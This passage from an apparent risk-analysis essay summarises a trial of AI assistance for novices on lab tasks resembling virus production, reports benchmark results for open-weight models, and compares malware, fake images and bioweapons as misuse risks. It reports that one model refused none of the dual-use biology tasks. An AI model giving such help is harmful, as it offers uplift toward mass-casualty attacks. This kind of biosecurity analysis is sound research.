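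*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours' training in using AI models before the researchers assigned the groups.

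For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. The virus was a kind widely used in gene therapy. The researchers told the participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
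|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI models therefore didn't help more people complete the core tasks. They did seem to help with growing cells, although the difference was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also generally got further, with a larger share of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

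Only nine people completed the core tasks, which is too few to rule out a substantial effect. The result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

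The participants' experience also suggests a modest benefit from AI. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for a harder task, and novices could not easily tell. By the end, people with AI thought it had helped them less than they had at first, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

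The trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to obtain a laboratory and supplies without attracting attention. But an attacker might spend years on the project, and the models the participants used are now more than a year old. Leading open-weight models have recently been only a few months behind closed ones in general ability, so people can probably now download a model at least as good as those.

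The novice hackers tested by Che and colleagues also got somewhat further with AI help. AI agents have since taken over many of the remaining steps in hacking, because every step happens on a computer. In biology, an agent can give a novice better laboratory instructions, but the novice still has to do the physical work, such as keeping the cells alive.

### Open-weight models and biology

Open-weight models are doing well on computer-based biology tests. The Next Web reports that in SaferAI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology as well as hacking. It refused none of the biology tasks either, although they were dual-use, meaning the same knowledge could help someone do legitimate research or cause harm.

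This is concerning, but the laboratory trial is a good reason not to treat test scores as a measure of what a novice could do. The models in that trial had also done well on biology tests, yet they made little difference to how many people finished. The scores may matter more for people who have laboratory training but lack specialist knowledge. There are far fewer of them than novices, but the trial provides almost no evidence about them.

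SaferAI's finding also suggests that some developers aren't using the precautions available to them. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data is a small burden for them, and the worst case is a pandemic, so filtering makes sense even if its benefit is uncertain.

### When the malware record applies

Fake images and biology differ from malware in opposite ways, and four features account for most of the difference.

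| | Breaking into computers | Fake sexual images | Spreading a disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common is the motive? | Common | Common, including among teenagers | Very rare |
| How much work remains away from the computer? | Little, until the attacker wants money | Almost none | Most of it |
| How fast can defenders adapt? | Hours to months | They can remove copies, but not undo the exposure | Months or years |
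| How large is the worst case? | Billions of dollars | Severe for each victim, but usually one victim at a time | Millions of deaths |

The number of people an easier tool attracts depends on how common the motive is. VCL and AOHell gained users quickly because there were many bored teenagers. When hardly anyone wants to do something, making it easier adds few attempts, but there are also too few past attempts to learn from.

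Work that can't be done on a computer limits how much a model can help. Someone making fake sexual images doesn't have to do any such work, and a data thief has to do it only after the victim has lost the data, when he tries to turn it into cash. Someone planning a biological attack has to do it before causing any harm.

How quickly defenders respond affects how much harm each successful misuse does. Much of the reassuring evidence from the 1990s depended on people cleaning infected computers faster than viruses could spread. That evidence doesn't apply to harms that nobody can undo, or that defenders need a year to stop.

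A high failure rate is reassuring only if the harm from a successful attempt is limited. If 98 per cent of attempts to break into small companies fail, the rest are a serious but manageable problem, but the same failure rate for attempts to start a pandemic would still be catastrophic.

These features can also change. If commercial laboratories ran experiments for anyone who ordered online, customers would no longer need the practical skills that most of the novices lacked. Biology would then look more like the booter trade, where customers pay for a result they couldn't produce themselves. The risk of misuse would depend heavily on how carefully the laboratories checked their orders.
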